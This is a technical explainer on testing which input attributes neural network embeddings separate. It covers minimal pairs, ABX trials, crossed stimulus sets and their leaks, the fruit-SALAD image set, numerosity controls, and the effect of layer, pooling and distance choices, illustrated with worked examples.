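# Testing whether a neural representation separates attributes, using matched stimuli

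## What a matched-stimulus test asks

A matched-stimulus test shows which differences between inputs are reflected in a neural network's internal vectors. The experimenter picks a few properties of the input, such as colour and shape, and prepares inputs that differ in only one of them. The experimenter then runs each input through the network and measures the distances between the resulting vectors. Researchers who study speech, text and images use these tests.

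A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and produces a new list. The list that a given layer produces for an input is the input's *embedding* at that layer. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 512 marks a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between the embeddings of two inputs. We can use the ordinary straight-line distance or one based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The choice of layer also matters. For example, *Chameleon* (2026), a system that inserts objects into pictures of a different style, takes style from layers 12 to 14 of an image network and content from layers 18 to 20.

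Sometimes an engineer decides in advance what the distance between two vectors should track. In *Neural Approaches to Spoken Content Embedding*, Settle (2023) trains networks to turn recordings of spoken words into fixed-length vectors that are similar for recordings of the same word and dissimilar for different words. Many widely used networks were trained on a broader objective, and nobody specified what should count as close. Two pictures can be similar in content or in style, and you can't tell from a single high similarity score which similarity produced it.

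The answer can differ between networks trained on the same images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained two image networks with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images. One was a CLIP model, which learns to match images with their captions, and the other was a DINO model, which learns from images alone. They then searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to share an object or written text, while pairs that were close only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style.

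That is suggestive, but pairs from the web differ in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues followed up with simpler pictures. The average similarity between images of different letters and digits was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP. For plain patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. The gap for patterns is only 0.019, which is weak support for the claim that DINO is more sensitive to visual patterns than CLIP. The set also had no examples of the same letter drawn in two ways. Comparing the effect of what a picture shows with the effect of how it looks requires pictures that vary each while holding the other fixed.

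### Four drawings and the distances between them

An invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a network turns each of four drawings into an embedding of two numbers. The red circle goes to (0, 0), the blue circle to (3, 0), the red square to (0, 1) and the blue square to (3, 1). The drawings are the *stimuli*, and colour and shape are their *attributes*, properties that can take different values. These are the straight-line distances:

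| | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Blue circle | 3 | 0 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 3.16 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue square | 3.16 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The red circle and the blue circle form a *minimal pair*, meaning they differ in one attribute and agree in the other. The distance is 3 for both minimal pairs that differ in colour and 1 for both that differ in shape. When colour and shape change together, the distance is the square root of 10, about 3.16. The four drawings form a *crossed set*, which contains every combination of the colours and shapes.

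Without the blue circle and the red square, all the squares are blue and all the circles are red, and the only distance left to measure is 3.16. An experimenter studying shape would report that squares lie 3.16 away from circles, more than three times the distance that shape produces by itself. Adding more red circles and blue squares, even a million, would not isolate the effect of shape, but adding one red square would, because it differs from a red circle only in shape.

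In real collections, attributes often vary together. A network's embeddings may place paintings of one movement near each other because the paintings share a style, or because painters have their own habits and each painting is close to others by the same painter. *Style or Signature?* (2026) addresses this by classifying each painting's style from its nearest neighbours, then repeating the classification with the painter's other works left out.

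### Ripe apples and red apples

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with fruit. An experimenter shows apples to a participant, records brain activity and looks for a neural response that represents ripeness. If the apples are a variety in which red fruit tends to be ripe and green fruit does not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this by using a variety that can be green even when ripe, so that colour and ripeness vary independently.

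Pohl and colleagues give the notions involved an exact form. Write *s* for the feature of interest (ripeness), *n* for some other feature (colour) and *r* for the response. H(s) is the entropy of *s*, a measure of how uncertain its value is. I(s; r) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing *r* reduces that uncertainty. A vertical bar means "given". Then:

sensitivity of *r* to *s* = I(s; r) / H(s)

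invariance of *r* to *n* = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is 1 when the feature can be determined completely from the response and 0 when the response carries no information about it. Invariance to colour is 1 when the response to equally ripe apples does not depend on their colour.

Sensitivity and invariance scores can be badly misleading when two attributes vary together. In the extreme case, every red apple is ripe and every green apple is unripe. Suppose a response follows colour alone, with a little noise. Its sensitivity to ripeness is high, and its invariance to colour is a perfect 1, because colour never varies among ripe apples and so cannot explain any variation in the response. A response to ripeness itself would produce the same two results. Once colour and ripeness vary independently, the colour response's sensitivity to ripeness falls to 0 and its invariance to colour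 drops close to 0.

Making the attributes independent can limit how far a result generalizes. Pohl and colleagues point out that any such measurement depends on the experimental setup, and that a constrained setup may hide dependencies that exist in natural environments. For example, a result from a crossed set of apples may not hold for the apples in an ordinary orchard.

These two measures also leave out how far the embedding moves when an attribute changes. Suppose the four drawings appear equally often. The embedding identifies each one exactly, so its sensitivity is 1 and its invariance is 0 for both colour and shape. These values would stay the same if a change of colour moved the embedding by 3,000 and a change of shape moved it by a thousandth. Measuring distance preserves this difference in size, which matters to anyone who searches, sorts or groups inputs by distance, since a large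 shift can obscure a small one.

### Five different claims about an attribute

The claim that a network "represents" colour can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An attribute is *present* when changing it shifts the embedding consistently across minimal pairs. In the four drawings, going from red to blue adds (3, 0) to the embeddings of both the circle and the square, so colour is present. An edit can move embeddings without moving them consistently. *StyleComposer* (2026), which describes a method for combining visual styles, tests for consistency in CLIP's image embeddings by applying the same kind of edit to several scenes and comparing the directions in which their embeddings move. A reusable direction would give cosines near 1, but the cosines were far lower, and the shifts grouped by scene instead of by edit.

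An attribute is *separated* when stimuli that share its value are closer together than stimuli that do not, with other attributes controlled. Showing this takes many comparisons between distances, with this control in each one. *fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025), a software library for such comparisons, illustrates the control with fruit: the test concerns the kind of fruit, all the items have the same colour, and size varies. Both attributes are separated in the four drawings, but shape only narrowly, since the red circle is 3 away from the blue circle, which has the same shape, and 3.16 away from the blue square.

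An attribute can be present in a representation without being separated from other attributes. Suppose another network's embeddings are single numbers: −2 for the red square, −1 for the blue square, 0 for the red circle and 1 for the blue circle. Going from red to blue always adds 1, so colour is present. Yet the red circle is closer to the blue square than to the red square. When each drawing is compared with the two drawings of the other shape, the one of the same colour is closer in two cases out of four, which is no better than chance.

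An attribute is *prominent* relative to another when it affects the distance more. The evidence comes from comparing one stimulus with two others, each of which shares only one of the two attributes with it. The red circle is at distance 1 from the red square, which shares its colour, and at distance 3 from the blue circle, which shares its shape. Colour is therefore more prominent than shape, although shape is separated too. The question about what a picture shows and how someone drew it is a question about prominence.

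An attribute is *readable* when a probe, a small classifier that the experimenter trains on embeddings, recovers its value from the embeddings of stimuli it was not trained on. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on those stimuli. What a probe can recover depends on its type. On the number line just described, the colours run red, blue, red, blue, so a probe with a single cut-off classifies at most three of the four correctly, while a probe with three cut-offs can classify all four.

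An attribute is *used* when changing its trace inside the network changes the output in the corresponding way. Only an intervention, a change to the network's internal state while it runs, gives direct evidence of this. With the four drawings, one would feed in the red circle, raise the second coordinate of its embedding from 0 to 1, and see whether the network now outputs "square". One can't predict the result from the table of distances, because the second coordinate might have no effect on later layers. Pohl and colleagues call the corresponding property of a neural response functionality. One of their examples is an experiment on monkeys in which stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion biased the animals' reports towards that direction.

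### Where the method comes from

Psychologists have long used match-to-sample tasks, in which a subject perceives a sample and then judges whether another stimulus matches it. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) tests computational models with 43 tasks of this kind, in which the match depends on an object's position, identity or category. In 1950, W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs described a similar listening test, which they called ABX. The listener hears sound A, then B, then X, and decides whether X sounds more like A or B.

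The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, which shows that English treats the two vowels as distinct units of sound, or phonemes. Mid-twentieth-century linguists used such pairs to identify the phonemes of unfamiliar languages. The term is now used well beyond speech, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply it to sentences and images. For each image, their test set includes 99 others with the same content in different styles and 99 with different content in the same style.

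In 2013 Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues, in *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task*, applied the listening test to minimal pairs and replaced the listener with a computation. They used recordings of 20 American English speakers pronouncing syllables of one consonant and one vowel. In a typical trial, A is "ba" and B is "ga", both from one speaker, and X is "ba" from another. The computer chooses whichever of A and B is closer to X, and the error rate is the share of wrong choices.

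Researchers at the time usually trained a classifier on the speech features and measured how well it did. Schatz and colleagues objected that this takes a good deal of labelled data, and that a powerful classifier may compensate for defects in the features being evaluated. They also criticized an earlier task in which Carlin, Jansen and Hermansky compared every word in a corpus with every other. That task needed no classifier, but its score depended on the corpus's mix of similar and distinct words, and of long and short ones. With minimal pairs, the experimenter knows exactly which sound has changed.

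Neuroscientists developed their own method based on distances. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed tabulating the dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of stimuli, as in the table for the four drawings. Because the rows and columns are stimuli, whatever produced the responses, a researcher can compare the table from a brain scan with one from a network or from human judgements without first working out which neuron corresponds to which unit. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down, an idea close to prominence.

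However, agreement between two whole tables does not show which attributes produced it. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems, one deriving similarity from the straight-line distance between inputs and the other from the angle between them. The systems produced highly correlated tables for a set of points standing for birds and bicycles, but tables with a low correlation for points standing for dogs and airplanes. Among the birds and bicycles, distance and angle happened to be correlated, much as colour and shape are in a collection of red circles and blue squares.

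## Building a stimulus set in which one attribute varies

The four drawings of red and blue circles and squares were imaginary, so they differed only in color and shape. Real stimuli also differ in unintended ways. An image generator may draw its red circles larger than its blue ones, and a speaker may say one word more loudly than another. A *leak* is an unintended difference that accompanies the attribute being varied.

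An experimenter who wants to test colour and shape with real drawings would go through these steps:

1. Name the attributes and list their values: red and blue, circle and square.
2. List the *nuisance attributes*, meaning other properties that could affect the embedding, such as size, position and background. Decide for each one whether to fix it or vary it at random.
3. Cross colour with shape.
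4. Make several instances of each combination, which differ only in the nuisance attributes left free.
5. Check that each drawing shows the intended colour and shape, and that no nuisance attribute varies along with either.
6. Discard the failures and replace them, so that every combination keeps the same number of instances.

In step 2, fixing a nuisance attribute gives the cleanest comparison. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately people judge simple graphical marks. Each image had one mark on a white canvas of 500 by 500 pixels. The mark varied in one property, such as length, and kept default values for the rest, such as a tilt of 0° and a lightness of 50%. The drawback of fixing tilt is that a result for level marks may not hold for tilted ones.

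Random variation covers more cases but requires more images, because in a small set a nuisance attribute can correlate with the tested attribute by accident. Suppose a set has two circles and two squares, and a coin toss decides whether each drawing is large or small. There is a one in eight chance that both circles are one size and both squares the other. With ten instances of each drawing, each sized by its own coin toss, the chance that all the circles are one size and all the squares the other is about one in 550 billion.

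### Why each combination needs several instances

The strictest ABX trial for shape keeps everything else the same, so X and A are both red circles and B is a red square. If the set has only one red circle, A and X are the same image. The network gives both the same embedding, so the distance between them is 0, and the trial counts as correct as long as the red square gets a different embedding. Even a network that had learned nothing could pass this way, and so would comparing the images by file size.

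If the set contains two or more red circles, A and X can be different drawings with the same colour and shape. The distances between drawings that share a colour and shape also provide a scale for the other distances. A distance of 3 between a red circle and a blue one is large if two red circles are typically 0.5 apart, but small if they are typically 5 apart.

In a crossed set, each instance needs one stimulus for every combination of attribute values. With two attributes of ten values each, 100 instances require 10,000 stimuli. A third attribute with ten values would raise the total to 100,000.

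### Sources of stimuli and their typical leaks

| Source | What the experimenter controls | Typical leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Every setting of the drawing program | Geometry, since a larger shape also covers more pixels |
| Image generators | The prompt and sometimes a reference image | Pose, background or colour changes along with the requested attribute |
| Translations and paraphrases | The meaning, approximately | Shared names, numbers and words, and differences in length |
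| Templates with one word changed | All the other words | The identity, length and frequency of the changed word |
| Recorded speech | The speaker and the script | Room, microphone, loudness and speaking rate |
| Synthesised speech | The voice and the wording | Artefacts common to all clips in one voice |

Even in a very simple rendered image, varying one attribute can change how much information the image gives about another. When Lee and colleagues let the area of a mark vary, people judged its luminance more accurately. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because a larger mark shows more of the colour. If so, the improvement comes from the images and tells us little about how people combine area with luminance.

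Image generators and editing tools offer less control, because the experimenter requests a change but doesn't choose which pixels it alters. A widely used set of "cue-conflict" images combines the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, for instance by redrawing a photograph in a new surface pattern. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points to images in this set where the software separated the two imperfectly, leaving the shape or the texture ambiguous. The set is also incompletely crossed, with 1,280 images out of the 7,680 possible combinations of its 160 shape images and 48 texture images.

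The main worry with paraphrases is that a sentence usually shares more words with its own paraphrase than with an unrelated sentence, so a network could place the two close together without encoding their meaning. Translation removes most of the shared words, but names and digits often stay the same.

Sentences built from a template such as "The Sun is a ..." differ in only one word, but that word can itself make their representations differ, regardless of the attribute being tested. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Language networks process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the paper uses the embedding at the last token. If the sentences have no full stop, that token is "star" in one and "planet" in the other, so the embeddings differ simply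 because the words do. Adding a full stop gives both sentences the same last token, so any difference in the embeddings there must come from the network's processing of the earlier words.

Vicidomini measured this leak at the input layer, before the network has combined any words, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC at this layer was 0.500, or chance, with the full stop and averaged 0.534 across six models without it.

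Including the full stop had a large effect on a later result, though its effect here looks negligible. With the full stop, a probe that used the whole embedding outperformed a single direction by 0.094 on average. Without it, the gap fell to 0.016, which would have suggested that truth takes up only one direction in nearly every model.

Templates also produce sentences that few people would write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found that testing machine translation models on minimal pairs of sentences can give false positives, so the results may not predict how a model behaves in general. They recommend building the pairs from machine-generated text, which is closer than human reference translations to what a translation system produces in use.

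Whether an unintended difference between speech recordings matters depends on which attribute the experimenter is testing. If each speaker records at home, the room changes with the speaker, and a network could pass a test of separating speakers on echo alone. A test of "ba" against "ga" is safer if A and B come from one speaker and X from another, as in the trials of Schatz and colleagues, because A and B then share a room. Synthesised speech avoids differences between rooms, but a synthesiser may lengthen one vowel more than another, so the experimenter still has to measure duration.

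### fruit-SALAD from start to finish

Ohm, Karjus and colleagues (2025) built *fruit-SALAD*, a set of 10,000 pictures, to compare how much weight different image networks give to what a picture shows and to its style. The pictures show ten kinds of fruit, such as apples and bananas, in ten artistic styles, such as watercolour and cubism. The set has 100 pictures of each combination.

The pictures come from Stable Diffusion XL, a generator that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into an image that fits a text prompt. Keeping a style consistent across many pictures is hard with prompts alone, so Ohm and colleagues made one reference image for each style, by trial and error, with prompts such as "cubistic painting of an apple, abstract art". They then used StyleAligned, a method that links the generator's processing of new images to its processing of a reference image, so that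 the style carries over. They ran each style's prompt 100 times for each of the ten fruits.

All the reference images show an apple, so some of the apple's roundness or colouring could carry over to the other fruits along with the style.

Ohm and colleagues then looked through the entire set in 100 grids of 100 pictures. They kept pictures with small faults, such as a fruit with two stems, and replaced those in which the fruit was badly deformed or the intended style was missing. They acknowledge that their own taste may have biased the result.

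They then ran an automatic check, which they call a self-recognition test. For each picture, they retrieved the 100 nearest neighbours in a model's embedding space and counted how many showed the same fruit in the same style. A perfect score is 100, and choosing 100 pictures at random would give an average of one. They averaged the counts over the 100 instances of each combination and took the highest average across models. A combination failed if this highest average was too low.

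Watercolour apples and oranges were the most difficult, and passed only after several rounds of new pictures. This may be because both fruits are round and watercolour blurs the details that distinguish them.

The self-recognition test can detect a combination whose pictures are too varied or too similar to those of another combination, but it can't detect most leaks. For example, if every watercolour orange had a grey background, the combination would pass more easily. Regenerating pictures until a model recognises them and then using the set to compare the same models is also somewhat circular. I expect the effect to be small, since one good score from any model was enough to pass.

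The comparison covers 23 models. Seventeen are trained networks, including several versions of CLIP and DINO. Three are measures based on file size or compression, and the other three are artificial references with known behaviour. The references use *one-hot* vectors, in which each position stands for one fruit or style and is 1 if the picture has it and 0 if it doesn't. One reference has positions only for the ten fruits, one has positions only for the ten styles, and one has all twenty.

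In the first reference, the straight-line distance between an apple in watercolour and an apple in a cubist style is 0, while the distance between any two different fruits is √2, or about 1.41. In the reference with twenty positions, changing only the fruit or only the style moves the vector by 1.41, and changing both moves it by 2. A researcher can compare a real network's distances with these values.

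For each model, Ohm and colleagues produced a heatmap, a coloured table with the 100 combinations as both rows and columns. Each cell shows the average of the 10,000 distances between the pictures of one combination and those of another. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which puts the coordinates on a common scale and removes the correlations between them. They sorted the half below the diagonal by style and the half above it by fruit. Blocks of short distances appear along the diagonal in the lower half if a network's distances follow style, and in the upper half if they follow fruit.

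Ohm and colleagues report salient differences between the models in how heavily fruit and style weigh. They present these differences as heatmaps and as a map that places models with similar heatmaps near each other, so the comparison is largely visual. The data could also support a numerical comparison. Of the 4,950 pairs of different fruit-style combinations, 450 differ only in style, 450 differ only in fruit and 4,050 differ in both. Comparing the average distances for the two groups of 450 would show which attribute is more prominent in a given network.

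### Attributes that cannot vary alone

Any fruit can appear in any style, but some attributes depend on each other by definition. If an image contains dots of equal size, their total area is the number of dots multiplied by the area of one dot, so adding dots must change the total area, the size of the dots, or both. Even if the total area *A* stays fixed, the total perimeter of *n* equal circles is 2√(πA*n*), which grows with the square root of the number.

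Researchers who study human number perception have dealt with this for a long time. In *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, participants judged whether an array had more or fewer than 15 dots. One third of the trials kept the dot size constant, one third the total area and one third the total perimeter. The arrays ranged from 8 to 30 dots, and going from the smallest array to the largest multiplies the other properties by these factors:

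| What stays constant | Dot radius | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot size | 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Total area | 0.52 | 1 | 1.94 |
| Total perimeter | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |

Every row has at least two values that differ from 1, so no single control isolates number. The usual solution is to run the test under several controls and check whether the result holds under all of them. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026) uses six sets of images showing one to nine items. The first set has black circles with the same total area. The second equalizes total circumference. The third also uses different shapes in the two images being compared, and the fourth lets the total areas of the two images differ at random. The fifth mixes circles, squares and triangles of various sizes within one image, and the sixth consists of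 clip art and similar pictures from a web search.

Wang and Varma ran these images through ResNet-50, an image network they had trained to classify photographs. They tested whether two embeddings become less similar as the ratio between the two numbers grows, as expected if the distances follow number. The relationship was strong in the first four sets and weaker in the last two.

In the first two sets, dots get smaller as their number rises, so a network that responded only to dot size could produce the same pattern of success. The fourth set provides better evidence because random differences in total area weaken the link between dot size and number. The weaker results in the fifth and sixth sets could mean that the network depends partly on uniform dots, or that the other differences between these images outweigh the effect of number.

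The choice of control can change a result considerably. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models to count objects in images. The three weakest models were right 20.2% of the time when object size was constant, 20.9% when the perimeter of the region containing the objects was constant, and 32.2% when total area was constant. In the images with constant total area, a single object is about 500 pixels wide and each of 100 objects is about 50 pixels wide, so the number can be worked out from the size of one object, which may have helped the weaker models. These scores come from the models' answers, but the same change in object size would also affect distances between embeddings.

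Another approach is to choose different attributes that can vary independently. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) uses dot images that DeWind and colleagues designed around three such attributes: number, size and spacing. "Size" combines the area of one dot with the total area of the dots, and "spacing" combines the density of the dots with the area they are spread over. Number can vary while "size" and "spacing" stay constant, but the properties they combine still change. For example, if the number of dots quadruples while "size" stays constant, the total area doubles and each dot's area halves.

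Sometimes, two attributes can't be combined freely. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, crossed the number of dots, from 1 to 30, with the proportion of them that are white. With one dot, that proportion can only be 0% or 100%. They grouped the proportions into seven levels, and an image needs at least six dots for all seven to be possible.

Cho and colleagues used three controls in their 18,000 images, for dot size, total area and the extent of the array. In the combined set, training on photographs made the directions for number and proportion in the embedding space more distinct. The researchers found the same change when they analysed the images for each control separately, so the result doesn't come from mixing images with different visual statistics.

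Vicidomini made true sentences false by replacing a content word, although inserting "not" seems the simplest method, as in "The Sun is not a star". Inserting "not" changes the number of tokens and shifts every later word to a new position, so the two sentences no longer match token by token. It also changes the sentence's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negative), which language models represent as well as truth.

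One of Vicidomini's experiments shows how serious the second problem is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a direction derived from affirmative sentences distinguished true from false affirmative sentences with an AUC of 0.981. For negated sentences, its AUC was 0.079, meaning it ranked the false sentence above the true one in about 92% of pairs. An experimenter who used "not" to create false sentences could easily mistake an effect of negation for an effect of truth.

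An experimenter can vary truth and polarity independently by writing four sentences for each fact: "The Sun is a star" (true, affirmative), "The Sun is a planet" (false, affirmative), "The Sun is not a planet" (true, negative) and "The Sun is not a star" (false, negative). The experimenter can then compare true and false sentences that have the same polarity and the same number of words. These sentences may still differ in their number of tokens, because a network's tokenizer may split one noun into more parts than another.

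### Checking the stimuli

People should judge both the attribute meant to change and the one meant to stay the same. *A Quantitative Analysis of the Taxonomy of Artistic Styles* describes a good test for the attribute that changes, which in this case is style. Participants saw four generated images with the same content, three in one style and the fourth in another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing gives 25% correct, so a much higher score means that the difference in style is visible. The three matching images came from three networks trained on the same collection, so they varied slightly within the style. A separate question, such as "Which fruit is this?", would check that the content is still recognizable after the change of style. The judges should be people who didn't make the stimuli, since the makers know what each picture is supposed to show.

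Software can measure most nuisance attributes. For every image in their set, Fu and colleagues record the area of each object, the total area, the area of the region containing the objects, their spacing and their coordinates, so anyone can check whether one of these varies with number. *Spatial frequency equalization does not prevent spatial–numerical associations* describes such a check on 96 pairs of dot images. For properties such as total surface, density and dot size, the difference between the two images in a pair was almost unrelated to the difference in number, with every R² (the share of variance explained) below 0.05.

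However, checking each property separately can miss what the properties reveal together. Total dot area divided by average dot area equals the number of dots, so the two properties together determine the number even when neither predicts it well alone. On a logarithmic scale, at least one of them must correlate with number. The experimenter can make both correlations small by varying dot size much more than number, but can't eliminate both.

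Publishing the measurements also helps, because "controlled" can describe very different amounts of variation. *From automatic integration to selective control* describes several properties of its dot images as being within narrow ranges, but the spread was about 2% for display brightness (124.1 ± 2.1) and about 55% for total surface area (2.37 ± 1.30). A wide spread is not a problem if it is the same for every value of the tested attribute, so reporting the figures separately for each value is most useful.

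The last check is to run the whole test with a measure too simple to detect the attribute. If the simple measure succeeds, the network may be succeeding for the same reason. For a test of meaning, the simple measure could be the number of shared words. Suppose X is "The committee rejected the plan", A is "The board turned the proposal down" and B is "The committee accepted the plan". B shares four of X's five words, so word overlap favours B, although A means the same as X. A network that chooses A must be using something other than word overlap.

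For images, one can compare the pixels directly. If every circle and square is centred on the canvas, two circles overlap almost completely, and a pixel comparison will group the drawings by shape. Placing the shapes at random positions removes most of that advantage. For dots, average brightness is a suitable baseline, and it should fail in Wang and Varma's first set, where all images at the same level of total area have the same number of black pixels.

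A simple measure such as file size can also group the stimuli correctly when nothing is wrong with them. A heavily textured painting usually makes a larger file than a flat drawing, and a pineapple probably makes a larger one than an orange. These differences are part of the style and the fruit, and removing them would leave odd-looking pictures. The experimenter should therefore report the simple measure's score next to the network's. If file size groups the fruits correctly 70% of the time and the network does so 72% of the time, the network's score is very weak evidence that it separates kinds of fruit by anything more than visual complexity.

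## Choosing the layer, the vector and the distance

The experimenter runs the stimuli through the network and records its internal vectors. A language network with 12 layers produces 12 vectors for every token, so a ten-token sentence gives 120. To get one distance between two sentences, the experimenter has to choose a layer, decide how to get one vector per sentence from it, and pick a distance formula. Any of these choices can change which attribute appears separated or prominent.

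### The layer and the position

Many researchers use one of the last layers. Ohm and colleagues, for example, used the last layer of some image networks and the second-to-last of others. Testing every layer takes little more computation, because a single pass through the network produces the outputs of all its layers.

Comparing layers is hard because a distance that works well at one layer may work badly at another. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared cosine similarities from four language models with human ratings of word similarity. In the raw embeddings, the last layers appeared to represent word meaning poorly. With all the coordinates on a common scale, similarities from the later layers matched the human ratings as well as those from the middle layers, or better.

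Within a layer, the experimenter can use the vector at one position or combine several. In GPT-2, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in most of GPT-2's layers, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. The last token is a better choice in such a network. For images, an average over the whole picture includes the background, so if the object fills a tenth of the canvas, nine tenths of the averaged vectors come from outside it.

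### Averaging and aligning

Averaging the vectors of all the tokens covers the whole sentence, but it can make the distance depend on length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. In DeBERTa, a language model that was not trained to compare sentences, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. In BGE, which was trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. In a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

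An effect of this size can produce a false finding. An earlier analysis had suggested that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, and these reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. So if A and B differ in length in a matched-stimulus test, that difference can leak into the result. The simplest precaution is to give all three texts in a triple the same length.

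Two recordings of the same spoken syllable rarely last equally long. A speech network produces one vector, or *frame*, for each short slice of sound, so a longer recording has more frames. Averaging the frames gives one vector per recording but discards their order. For example, if each frame is a single number, the sequences 1, 1, 4 and 4, 1, 1 both average 2, so the distance between their averages is 0.

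*Dynamic time warping* keeps the frames in order and stretches the sequences until they match as well as possible. It fills in a grid with a row for each frame of one recording and a column for each frame of the other. Each cell holds the smallest total distance for aligning the two recordings up to that pair of frames. The top left cell holds the distance between the two first frames. For every other cell, the program adds the distance between that cell's two frames to the smallest total in the neighbouring cells above, to the left, and diagonally up and left. The bottom right cell gives the total for the whole alignment. For 1, 1, 4 and 4, 1, 1 it is 6. For 1, 1, 4 and 1, 4, 4 it is 0, because both 1s in one sequence can align with the single 1 in the other, and likewise for the 4s. The experimenter still has to choose how to measure the distance between two frames.

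The second result also shows the drawback, which is that warping largely ignores duration. In Finnish, "tuli" means fire and "tuuli", with a longer vowel, means wind. If the frames within a vowel are nearly identical, warping will place the two words very close together even though the network produced more frames for "tuuli".

### One missing frame

Before aligning anything, the software has to cut the right frames out of a longer recording. While writing fastabx, Poli and colleagues found that the code for a widely used test, distributed with the speech benchmark Libri-Light, always left out the last frame. The ZeroSpeech 2021 challenge, a competition on learning from untranscribed speech, had used this code.

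Suppose frames are Δt apart, and frame *i* is centred at Δt/2 + iΔt. Both programs aim to keep every frame whose centre lies between the start and end of the sound, t_on and t_off. The first and last of these are:

first frame = t_on/Δt − 1/2, rounded up

last frame = t_off/Δt − 1/2, rounded down

Libri-Light computed both numbers correctly. However, a Python slice stops just before its second number, so the code should have used "last + 1" instead of "last".

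For a sound that runs from 100 to 200 milliseconds, with frames 20 milliseconds apart, the code kept frames 5 to 8 when it should have kept 5 to 9, so it lost one frame in five. It would lose one in three with frames 40 milliseconds apart, and one in two with frames 80 milliseconds apart. The error therefore penalizes networks with coarse frames most, which matters when comparing networks. fastabx has a setting that reproduces the old behaviour, so researchers can still compare new results with published ones.

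### Three distances

For two embeddings *x* and *y*, the three most common distances are:

Euclidean distance = √[Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

cosine distance = 1 − Σxᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Mahalanobis distance = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)]

Σ means a sum over all coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of *x*. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies across a collection of embeddings and how each pair varies together.

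Euclidean (straight-line) distance ignores how much each coordinate usually varies. A difference of 1 counts the same whether the coordinate ranges over thousands or barely varies.

Cosine distance ignores length, so (3, 1) and (30, 10) are at distance 0. It depends on where the origin is, because it compares directions from there. In the example of the four drawings, the red circle lies at (0, 0) and has no direction, so its cosine distance to the other drawings is undefined. When all the embeddings have length 1, cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, as Bouhsine (2026) shows in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, so cosine and Euclidean distance give the same ranking.

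Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the original size of the variation. It is the Euclidean distance after *whitening*, a transformation that removes the correlations between coordinates and gives each a standard deviation of 1. In the four drawings, the first coordinate takes the values 0, 3, 0 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second takes 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening only divides each by its standard deviation. A change of colour becomes 3/1.5 = 2, and a change of shape becomes 1/0.5 = 2.

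| Distance | Colour changes | Shape changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Cosine, after subtracting the average embedding | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

Colour is three times as prominent as shape by Euclidean distance and nine times as prominent by centred cosine distance, but the two are equally prominent by Mahalanobis distance. In this example, they would tie by Mahalanobis distance however far each attribute moved the embedding. Real embeddings also vary for other reasons, so the tie won't be exact, but the whitening in Mahalanobis distance still removes much of the difference in size that a test of prominence is meant to detect.

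The result also depends on the collection that S comes from. If the first coordinate had a standard deviation of 3 in a larger collection and the second still had 0.5, the distances would be 1 and 2, and shape would be more prominent. The collection also has to be large. For embeddings of 512 numbers, S has 131,328 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the collection has more than 512 stimuli.

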